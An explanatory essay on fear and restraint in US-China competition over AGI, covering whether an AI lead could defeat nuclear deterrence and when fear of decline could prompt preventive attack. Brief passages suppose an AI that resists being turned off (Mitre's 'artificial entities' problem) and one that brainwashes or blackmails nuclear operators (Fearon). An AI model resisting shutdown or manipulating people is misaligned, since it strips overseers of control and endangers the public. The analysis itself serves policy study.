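# Fear and restraint in great-power competition over artificial general intelligence

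## Why a lead in advanced AI alarms rival states

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each has reason to fear what the other would do if it pulled far ahead. The fear centres on two kinds of system. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do every kind of human cognitive work at least as well as humans, so one system could do the jobs of a programmer, a biologist and an intelligence analyst. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, just as chess programs already outclass every grandmaster.

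There is no agreed test for AGI. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a joint collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, could each define the term themselves. Most described a system that can do a general range of valuable tasks as well as a person, with some autonomy. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by RAND researchers Mitre and Predd, calls the threshold unknown and possibly unknowable. A rival government may therefore be unable to tell from outside whether the other side has crossed it.

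The most extreme fear is that a rival will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought into the debate. It means enough power to get the outcomes one wants against all rivals, and to keep that power. A state whose software could disable every other military and prevent it from recovering would have such an advantage. Whether AI could provide one depends largely on whether it could defeat nuclear forces, and specialists disagree about that.

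### How a small lead could become a large one

A lead of a few months matters little unless it grows, and it might grow because AI can do AI research. The number of skilled researchers limits how fast a laboratory can improve its models. If the models take over that work, the laboratory with the best models will improve them fastest, and its next models will widen the gap further.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is one of the leading American developers. As Lorica recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving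 its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate of "twice" is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other laboratories' models. Suppose a follower is eight months behind and keeps to the old pace. If the leader moves at twice that pace for a year, the follower will then need 20 months to reach the leader's position at that point. If the leader moves at 1.4 times the old pace, the follower will need about 13 months, and at 1.1 times, a little over nine. The lead could therefore barely change or more than double. This calculation also assumes that the follower copies nothing and gets no help from its own AI, and both assumptions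 are probably false.

Outsiders can see little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that someone looking only at released models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump in 2026. The acceleration appears when unreleased models are included. Even people with deep access, who have far more information than an intelligence service in Beijing, disagree about what they see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company's August account, finding it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

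A lead could also turn into power abruptly, through a military or cyber use that arrives with a new model. Rivals can watch a navy being built over decades, but a model that has become very good at breaking into computers can run in thousands of copies as soon as training ends. Current systems have a modest version of this ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai, so a country can be behind overall and still have AI that is useful for attack.

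### Five national security problems

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, set out the wider list of dangers for a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. The testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, grew out of a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. It asks what Washington would do if a laboratory announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans, at the touch of a button. The five problems are these:

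1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give whoever has it first a decisive new capability. Mitre's example is a "splendid" first cyber strike, one that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what military strength consists of, for instance by favouring those who hide over those who search, or mass over precision. Here the state that adopts the technology well may gain more than the state that invents it.
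3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware.
4. **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act with enough independence to count as a player on the world stage, and in the worst case resist being turned off.
5. **Instability.** The race itself might cause a conflict, whether or not AGI ever delivers what the racers expect.

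The problems on the list cannot be reduced to a single priority. Mitre has also stressed, in remarks summarised by NSI (2025), that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that hurries to reach a wonder weapon first has less time to make sure that the system stays under control.

### The language of fear and deterrence

Instability is the problem that most concerns relations between Washington and Beijing. Strategists have long explained it through the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. If one country builds a missile shield purely for protection, its neighbour may still fear that the shield would let that country attack without suffering retaliation. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article remains the standard treatment of the subject, argued that the dilemma is sharpest when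 attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI makes such preparations hard to tell apart because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. The same data centre can be used to design medicines and to find weaknesses in a power grid's defences.

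Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which such fears quickly compounded. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

Such fear can lead to two kinds of attack, which people often confuse. A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. A *preemptive attack* aims to head off an attack that the attacker believes is imminent, which is how Israel justified its strike on Egypt's air force in 1967. Sabotaging a laboratory that might reach AGI in two years would be preventive.

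In either case, states respond to the *perceived lead*, which is how far ahead a state believes its rival, or itself, to be, whatever the true gap. Mitre told the senators that beliefs about AGI's feasibility could become as critical as the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that a government that fears an AI-enabled disarming strike may act to prevent it, even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

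States try to prevent attacks through *deterrence*, which takes two forms. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. For example, a state might spread its AI computing over many hardened sites so that no single strike could stop the work. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an attack by threatening retaliation. A state might warn that it will respond to sabotage of a data centre with sabotage of its own, but after a covert cyberattack it may not know whom to punish.

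Between nuclear powers, the threat of punishment depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide it because they could still retaliate if an attacker destroyed every base on land. This capability makes a rival's other advantages tolerable, and a state that came to doubt its own would lose that reassurance.

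### Five races

Politicians tend to speak of "the AI race", as if there were one finishing line. Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, disputed this in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of July 2025. In their own summary, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China:

- to innovate, which is the familiar race for AGI;
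- to bring AI into military and intelligence organisations;
- to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption;
- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards;
- the "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety, and which both would do better to avoid.

They think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation but a much less secure position elsewhere. China leads the world in installing industrial robots. They also think China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons, while American agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models.

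If strength depends mostly on adoption, there is less reason to fear a sudden, total lead. A few months at the frontier would bring less advantage than the word "race" implies, and the side that is behind would have time and other ways to compete. But this argument depends on Kahl and Mitre's stated assumption that frontier models will become more accessible and that being first may not prove decisive. If AI research accelerates itself, the race to innovate could come to matter more than the other four. Governments do not know whether this will happen, and a cautious one will prepare for it.

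### Where the competition stands in December 2026

American models are ahead, but estimates of their lead vary widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself had conceded a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

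China's AI gap with the US seemed to be closing over the summer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that China's performance shortfall was 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

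Two months later, by contrast, a different measure showed a wider gap. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports the scores that the independent tester Artificial Analysis showed on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. It grew partly because the test now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complex tasks, where Chinese models are weaker, and partly because American models improved faster. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

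These figures conflict less than they appear to. A percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach the top score on an easy test, even if the time between them stays the same. Estimates in months avoid this problem and agree more closely. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity in October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a gap of up to nine months in late November. Six to nine months is a fair estimate for released models, with a recent shift in the Americans' favour. No public figure exists for unreleased models. Each government can find a respectable number to support the story it fears or prefers.

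The gap in computing capacity is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted and sized the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could handle, and inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Their estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of the interval is roughly an eighth.

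The shortage does not look temporary either. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power, with American export controls limiting its main ways to grow.

So far Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the hardware, partly through leaner methods. That may get harder when AI systems do a large share of the research, because a developer with too few chips can't run as many AI researchers. Huxiu makes this connection for Chinese readers, noting that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. The CFR analysis had already suggested that the American lead might be widening for this reason.

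### Three meanings of restraint

Nearly all proposals to make this competition safer call for restraint, meaning that a state chooses not to do something it could do to gain or exploit an advantage. The word covers three different choices.

*Slower development* means building less capable systems than one could, or building them later. For example, two governments might cap the size of the largest training runs. *No attack* means not bombing, hacking or otherwise sabotaging a rival's AI programme despite being able to. *No exploitation* means holding a lead without using it to coerce or disarm others. For example, a state that could shut down its rival's power grid would never use that ability to make demands.

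A state can show restraint by slowing down, by not attacking its rival, or by not exploiting a lead. Either side can slow down, but the side that is behind is usually more tempted to attack, and only the side that is ahead has a lead to exploit. A state can also show one kind of restraint without the others. It might race as fast as it can without attacking a rival's laboratories, or agree to a slowdown while keeping saboteurs ready in case the other side cheats. These choices also affect one another. A government that trusts the leading state not to exploit its lead has less reason to attack or to hurry.

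That trust is scarce, which leaves the questions of what fear of a rival's lead makes states do and what, if anything, could restrain them.

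## Could an AI lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can do to a weaker one. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Stanford political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet which no great power can safely invade. Before 1945, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally to deter an invasion, but now it can do so if enough of its warheads would survive an attack.

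If nuclear deterrence holds, a nuclear-armed state could lose markets, influence and perhaps some disputed territory to a rival with an AI lead, but the rival could not conquer it. If AI defeats deterrence, the fear of a decisive strategic advantage is well founded.

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the question in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, described three ways to defeat nuclear deterrence. An attacker could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once. It could disable the networks that carry launch orders, so that surviving weapons aren't launched. Or it could build missile defences that stop the rival's retaliation. A serious plan would probably combine all three, since each would cover gaps in the others.

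### The case that it could

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim that an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that if AI improves explosively, it could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in a few months. He says the leader's military advantage would then be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

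In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals by other means while nuclear deterrence still works, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance. They suggest that a strategic monopoly might come from technologies such as sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, or a missile shield that stops retaliation. They don't show that any of these would work. They rely more on the claim that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so its owner could try many routes, including some that nobody has thought of.

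Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. In the most plausible scenario Winter-Levy could construct, AI would combine many faint clues from sonar, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and the slight surface wake that satellite radar might detect. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the sensors found. There is some precedent for this, since the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

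The speed of discovery matters as much as any single sensor. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. A century of progress at the earlier pace would then arrive by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines makes its first deployment. The navy began building the first in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and it plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If an adversary found a basic weakness in the design, the navy could not replace the fleet in a year or two.

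The tenfold figure is illustrative, and there is little evidence for it. Pruet and colleagues point to AI that separates magnetic signals from noise and to AI-assisted searches for better superconductors, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. But they report no confirmed breakthrough in superconductors, and none of the security experts they interviewed felt able to predict the outcome.

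### Why a disarming strike is so hard

Fearon objects to arguments that grant an AI any capability the laws of physics allow, because every defence then fails by assumption. He asks instead what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, if a general chooses between two routes of attack by tossing a coin in a closed room, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the information.

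His main point is that the attacker must destroy almost all of the submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at nearly the same moment. Destroying most of them isn't enough, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, as Winter-Levy notes. Even a first strike with a 95% success rate, which would be superb for most military operations, would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged in the view of Winter-Levy and Lalwani, as reported by Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them.

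An attacker needs good reason to believe that a disarming strike will work, but it cannot rehearse one. An air traffic system is also enormously complex, but it runs every day and its operators learn from its faults. A disarming strike would happen only once and depend on thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people. AI could improve simulations of the strike, but they would still rest on guesses about the enemy's hidden systems. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the probability of success.

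Lalwani asks whether a president would simply accept an AI system's claim to know, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A president probably wouldn't in calm conditions, but the answer is less clear in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems can be confident and wrong. The impossibility of testing therefore restrains a frightened leader less than a careful one.

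The defender can also make the search harder. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, examines this problem in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In Fearon's summary, an attacker must combine readings from many kinds of sensor into one correct picture, which may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. Decoys can make the task harder still. Geist also expects AI to help those who deceive by acting as a "fog of war machine", as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls it. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine as a possible superweapon because it could also conceal an attacker's intentions.

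Geist's point about computation is strongest when combined with the requirement that an attack succeed almost completely. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and good approximations are often enough. For example, a chess program can beat a grandmaster without solving chess. But an approximate answer is much less useful to an attacker who must find every submarine.

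Practical obstacles at sea support the same conclusion. Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could field enough underwater drones to watch even part of the ocean continuously, since most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. Defenders can jam or sabotage sensors, or fool them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can use the same sensing technology for protection. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least the next 20 years. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, states could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

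Fearon proposes protecting nuclear systems from hacking by *air-gapping* them, which means keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks. States already do this to a significant degree and could do it more rigorously. Where radio is unavoidable, they could combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. An attacker that disabled communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the nuclear forces, and adds that nuclear deterrence might be a fairly minor worry in that case.

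He thinks a perfect missile shield would be harder to achieve than a disarming strike and still would not be enough to defeat deterrence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably in flight. A state that lost faith in its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities ahead of time, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

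In a forthcoming manuscript, Coates also concludes that a state is unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) bases its definition of the term on that manuscript and requires the advantage to last indefinitely. To gain it, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to less than a disaster, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. The requirement that the advantage last indefinitely may be less strict in practice than it sounds, because a state that disarmed its rival during one brief window could use the time afterwards to prevent the rival from recovering.

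### One hundred hidden warheads

Destroying all of a state's nuclear warheads is hard even for an attacker that is very likely to destroy any one of them. Suppose a state hides 100 warheads separately, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average, one warhead would survive, and there would be about a 63% chance that at least one remained to hit a city.

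| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Missile defence improves these odds because it has to stop only the warheads that survive the strike. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If one interceptor met each surviving warhead in the 99% case, the chance that no warhead got through would rise from 37% to 64%. With two interceptors per warhead, it would be 82%. These figures assume that decoys fool none of the interceptors.

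The example is too favorable to the defender in one respect, because warheads are carried in groups. If the same 100 were on five submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, it would sink all five 95% of the time. An average of one warhead would still survive, but only because at least 20 would survive on the rare occasions when a submarine escaped. A state's protection depends on how many targets an attacker must find separately, and in peacetime that number can be small. Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most nuclear states have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea.

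### When one flaw disables everything

The calculation depends even more on the assumption of independence. Suppose all 100 warheads need orders from one command network, and the attacker has a cyberweapon with a 99% chance of disabling it. Each warhead is still 99% likely to be out of action, and the average number left is still one. But the chance that none can be launched rises from 37% to 99%, because the attacker needs only one success instead of 100 separate ones. In the remaining 1% of cases, it faces the entire arsenal.

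Shared weaknesses of this kind are the best reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion. They aren't limited to software, since a new way of detecting one quiet submarine might reveal every submarine of the same design. Still, networks are the obvious worry, and Rodriguez reports that Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard a cyberattack on them as perhaps the most plausible way for AI to prevent retaliation. Such an attack might cut off a bunker 700 metres underground from its missiles even if no AI-guided strike could destroy the bunker. AI is also improving faster at breaking into computers than at finding submarines.

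Most of Fearon's countermeasures can be seen as ways to keep weapons from failing together. An air gap separates one system from the next, and a second means of delivery does not share the first one's faults. British missile submarines already carry sealed letters from the prime minister with orders in case the government has been destroyed. A more dangerous method is to automate retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

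Relying on a single flaw is also dangerous for the attacker. It can't test the cyberweapon on the real network without risking discovery, and the defender may have repaired the flaw or planted it as a trap. Suppose the attacker's analysts report a 99% chance of success, but there is a one-in-five chance that they have misunderstood the network and the weapon will do nothing. The chance of success is then about 79%. That is better than 37%, but the attacker would be accepting roughly a one-in-five risk of full nuclear retaliation.

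### Could cheap hardware change the answer?

The most detailed recent reply to the sceptics, Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), relies on cost rather than on extraordinary sensors. Pimpale argues that tracking submarines and shooting down missiles have always been possible in principle, but prohibitively expensive at the necessary scale. The key quantity is the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's cost stays the same, the advantage shifts to the defender.

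Pimpale's scenario is set in the mid-2030s and requires AI that does most engineering and office work, but not superintelligence. Satellites with radar and laser sensors search the oceans for submarines, and underwater drones follow the ones they detect. The attacker strikes by surprise in peacetime. Missiles fired from submarines near the enemy coast arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Very accurate, low-yield warheads reduce civilian deaths from millions to perhaps tens of thousands, which makes the attack easier for a government to contemplate. Around 100,000 interceptors in orbit shoot down any missiles launched in retaliation. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could develop this capability in two to five years.

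The article predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, but its example of an interceptor requires a hundredfold cut, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious on Pimpale's own figures. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies, so eliminating those costs entirely would reduce the total by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove roughly 70% to 80% of manufacturing costs. Pimpale expects some savings there, since a $100,000 navigation instrument may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

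But equal costs might be enough if the first strike had already destroyed most of the missiles. The sensors would then be the bigger difficulty. Satellite radar detects submarine wakes only in certain conditions, and lasers work only in clear weather and when the submarine is within about 200 metres of the surface. Pimpale accepts that neither can follow a submarine continuously, so continuous tracking depends on the drones, which Winter-Levy finds the hardest part to believe.

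Deterrence also depends on time, because a defender can respond to almost any danger it sees early enough. 100,000 interceptors would be hard to miss, but Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that technical progress has always been slow enough for rivals to rebuild their ability to retaliate, and that automated military research may deny them that time. Lalwani, who is sceptical overall, agrees that a very fast AI takeoff could change the calculation.

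Faster research does not mean equally fast construction. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic was on well-defined computer tasks. A new detector still needs sea trials, factories, launches and trained crews. Fearon expects these steps to delay even a brilliant idea, and Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the pace. The defender faces the same delays, and submarines take longer to build than decoys or paper codes.

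Fearon concludes that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution." On present evidence, he is probably right about a state with varied, well-hidden forces and several years to adapt, but his conclusion is firmer than his argument supports. The risk is greatest for a state with few weapons at sea, a centralised command system, and a rival whose AI improves faster than the state can rebuild its forces. China and the United States can both avoid that position, but only with continued effort.

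### What nuclear weapons would not prevent

A secure nuclear arsenal protects a state from conquest, but much less reliably from decline. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" by an American superintelligence. Its definition covers both the overthrow of the Communist Party and the loss of China's great-power status. China could keep every warhead and still lose that status if American AI transformed industry, finance and technology while China's fell behind.

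Conventional war also remains possible. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival considers less than vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. He mentions that China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders over time, because attackers have to cross open ground under improved surveillance. But he doesn't know whether one side might become able to shut down the other's military networks while protecting its own, which would greatly strengthen an attack in the short run.

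Coercion is harder to judge. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a government whose survival is at stake, because its threat to use them is believable. They do much less for a government facing repeated cyberattacks on its ports or pressure to open a market, because few would believe that it would risk its cities over either. A state with a large AI lead could win many such contests without provoking a nuclear response.

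The countermeasures are also dangerous. Fearon expects states to rebuild any second-strike capability that AI weakens, and warns that the resulting arms race could be risky as well as expensive. Pimpale expects larger arsenals, shorter decision times and more reliance on launching before the enemy's warheads land. Some of the measures that support Fearon's argument are alarming, including nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities, weapons on the seabed and missiles that nobody can contact after launch. Each makes a disarming strike less attractive but creates new chances for accident, theft or misjudgement. A government confident in its existing forces can avoid these measures, but one that wrongly believes it is about to be disarmed may do something more dangerous.

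Fearon's greatest worry about physical security is that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction in more hands. If it let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. At present, a terrorist who learns how to make a biological agent still has to produce and deliver it on a large scale, but a pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a small group that has no territory and may never be identified. Washington and Beijing share an interest in preventing this, as Washington and Moscow did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon expects cooperation to be harder this time because the research that would need monitoring also produces new medicines and vaccines.

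## When fear of falling behind could lead to attack

A state with secure nuclear forces can probably survive a rival's AI lead, but it may still expect to lose most disputes once the rival has grown stronger. If it can fight well today, its leaders may consider using that strength before it fades. Even a government with no wish to conquer anyone can be tempted to launch a preventive attack for this reason.

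War is puzzling because a deal would usually leave both sides better off. Suppose two states dispute a stretch of sea. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, but would suffer losses equal to a fifth of the sea's value by fighting. Each can then expect 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, of the sea's value from a war, but would get 0.5 from an even split without one.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might fight. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, because each has reason to bluff and to hide its plans. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no court can make a great power keep its word.

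Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But nobody would have believed the promise, because once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

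In this account, a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Chinese leaders might be sure that the United States would never use superintelligence to attack them, and still dread the terms it could impose on Taiwan, trade and technology. They would want the United States to promise not to exploit a lead, but American goodwill today does little to guarantee that it would keep such a promise.

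### A model of the choice

A two-period model, simplified from the versions that Fearon and later writers use, shows how large the feared decline must be before it could lead to attack. Let everything in dispute be worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If the state waits, its chance of winning falls to *p* − *d*. War reduces the state's payoff by *c* in every period, whether it wins or loses. The future counts *F* times as much as the present.

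If the declining state attacks now, it can expect *p* − *c* today and *F* times that amount in the future. If it waits, the most its rival can offer today to keep the peace is everything, which is worth 1. Later the rival will offer only *p* − *d* − *c*, because that is all the declining state could then get by fighting.

Attacking therefore improves the state's future by *d*, *F* times over. The price is what it gives up today, which is the difference between the whole prize and the expected result of a war, or 1 − *p* + *c*. Attack pays if the gain is larger than the price:

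*F* × *d* > 1 − *p* + *c*

The formula applies when *d* is no larger than *p* − *c*. If *d* is larger, the declining state would rather give up everything than fight later, so losing more strength can't make its position any worse.

If *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.2 and *F* = 10, the right-hand side is 0.7, so attacking is the better choice when *d* exceeds 0.07. A state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 42% therefore does better by fighting now, even if its rival offers it everything today. The next table gives the smallest such drop for other values, with *p* still at 0.5.

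| Cost of war (*c*) | *F* = 2 | *F* = 5 | *F* = 10 | *F* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | never | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | never | never | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | never | never | never | never |

Leaders have much more reason to attack if they believe that the next decade will permanently settle the balance of power, and AGI makes that belief more likely. Those who care mostly about the next few years have little reason to attack.

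The drop doesn't have to be likely. If the leaders fear a drop of 0.3 and give it a probability *q*, the expected drop is 0.3 × *q*, and attacking is the better choice when *q* exceeds about 0.23. A government could therefore have reason to attack even if it thinks its rival's breakthrough probably won't cause the drop.

The prospect of nuclear retaliation changes the result because it makes *c* at least as large as *p*. Fighting then yields nothing or less, so attacking is never worthwhile, however large the feared drop. If Fearon is right that AGI will not defeat well-hidden nuclear forces, an all-out war between the United States and China belongs in the bottom row. The remaining danger comes from attacks that leaders expect to stay small. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response,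 but nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies, perhaps not even the government that would have to respond.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single, sudden drop. If the same loss of 0.3 were spread evenly over ten periods, each step would be 0.03, well below the threshold, and the rising state could concede enough to keep the peace at every step. In the first period, it would have to concede 60% of what is in dispute. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several kinds of war that scholars used to treat separately. An economy that overtakes its rival over 30 years leaves time for a series of bargains, but AI that automates its own research might shift power too quickly for that.

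The model also gives the rising state everything saved by avoiding war. Suppose instead that war would also take 0.2 from the rival, and that the two states always split the savings evenly. The smallest drop that justifies an attack then rises from 0.07 to 0.27. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. If war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, even very patient states would fight only over a drop of more than 0.25. So the danger depends heavily on how the leader would share its gains. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit some of its new strength, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

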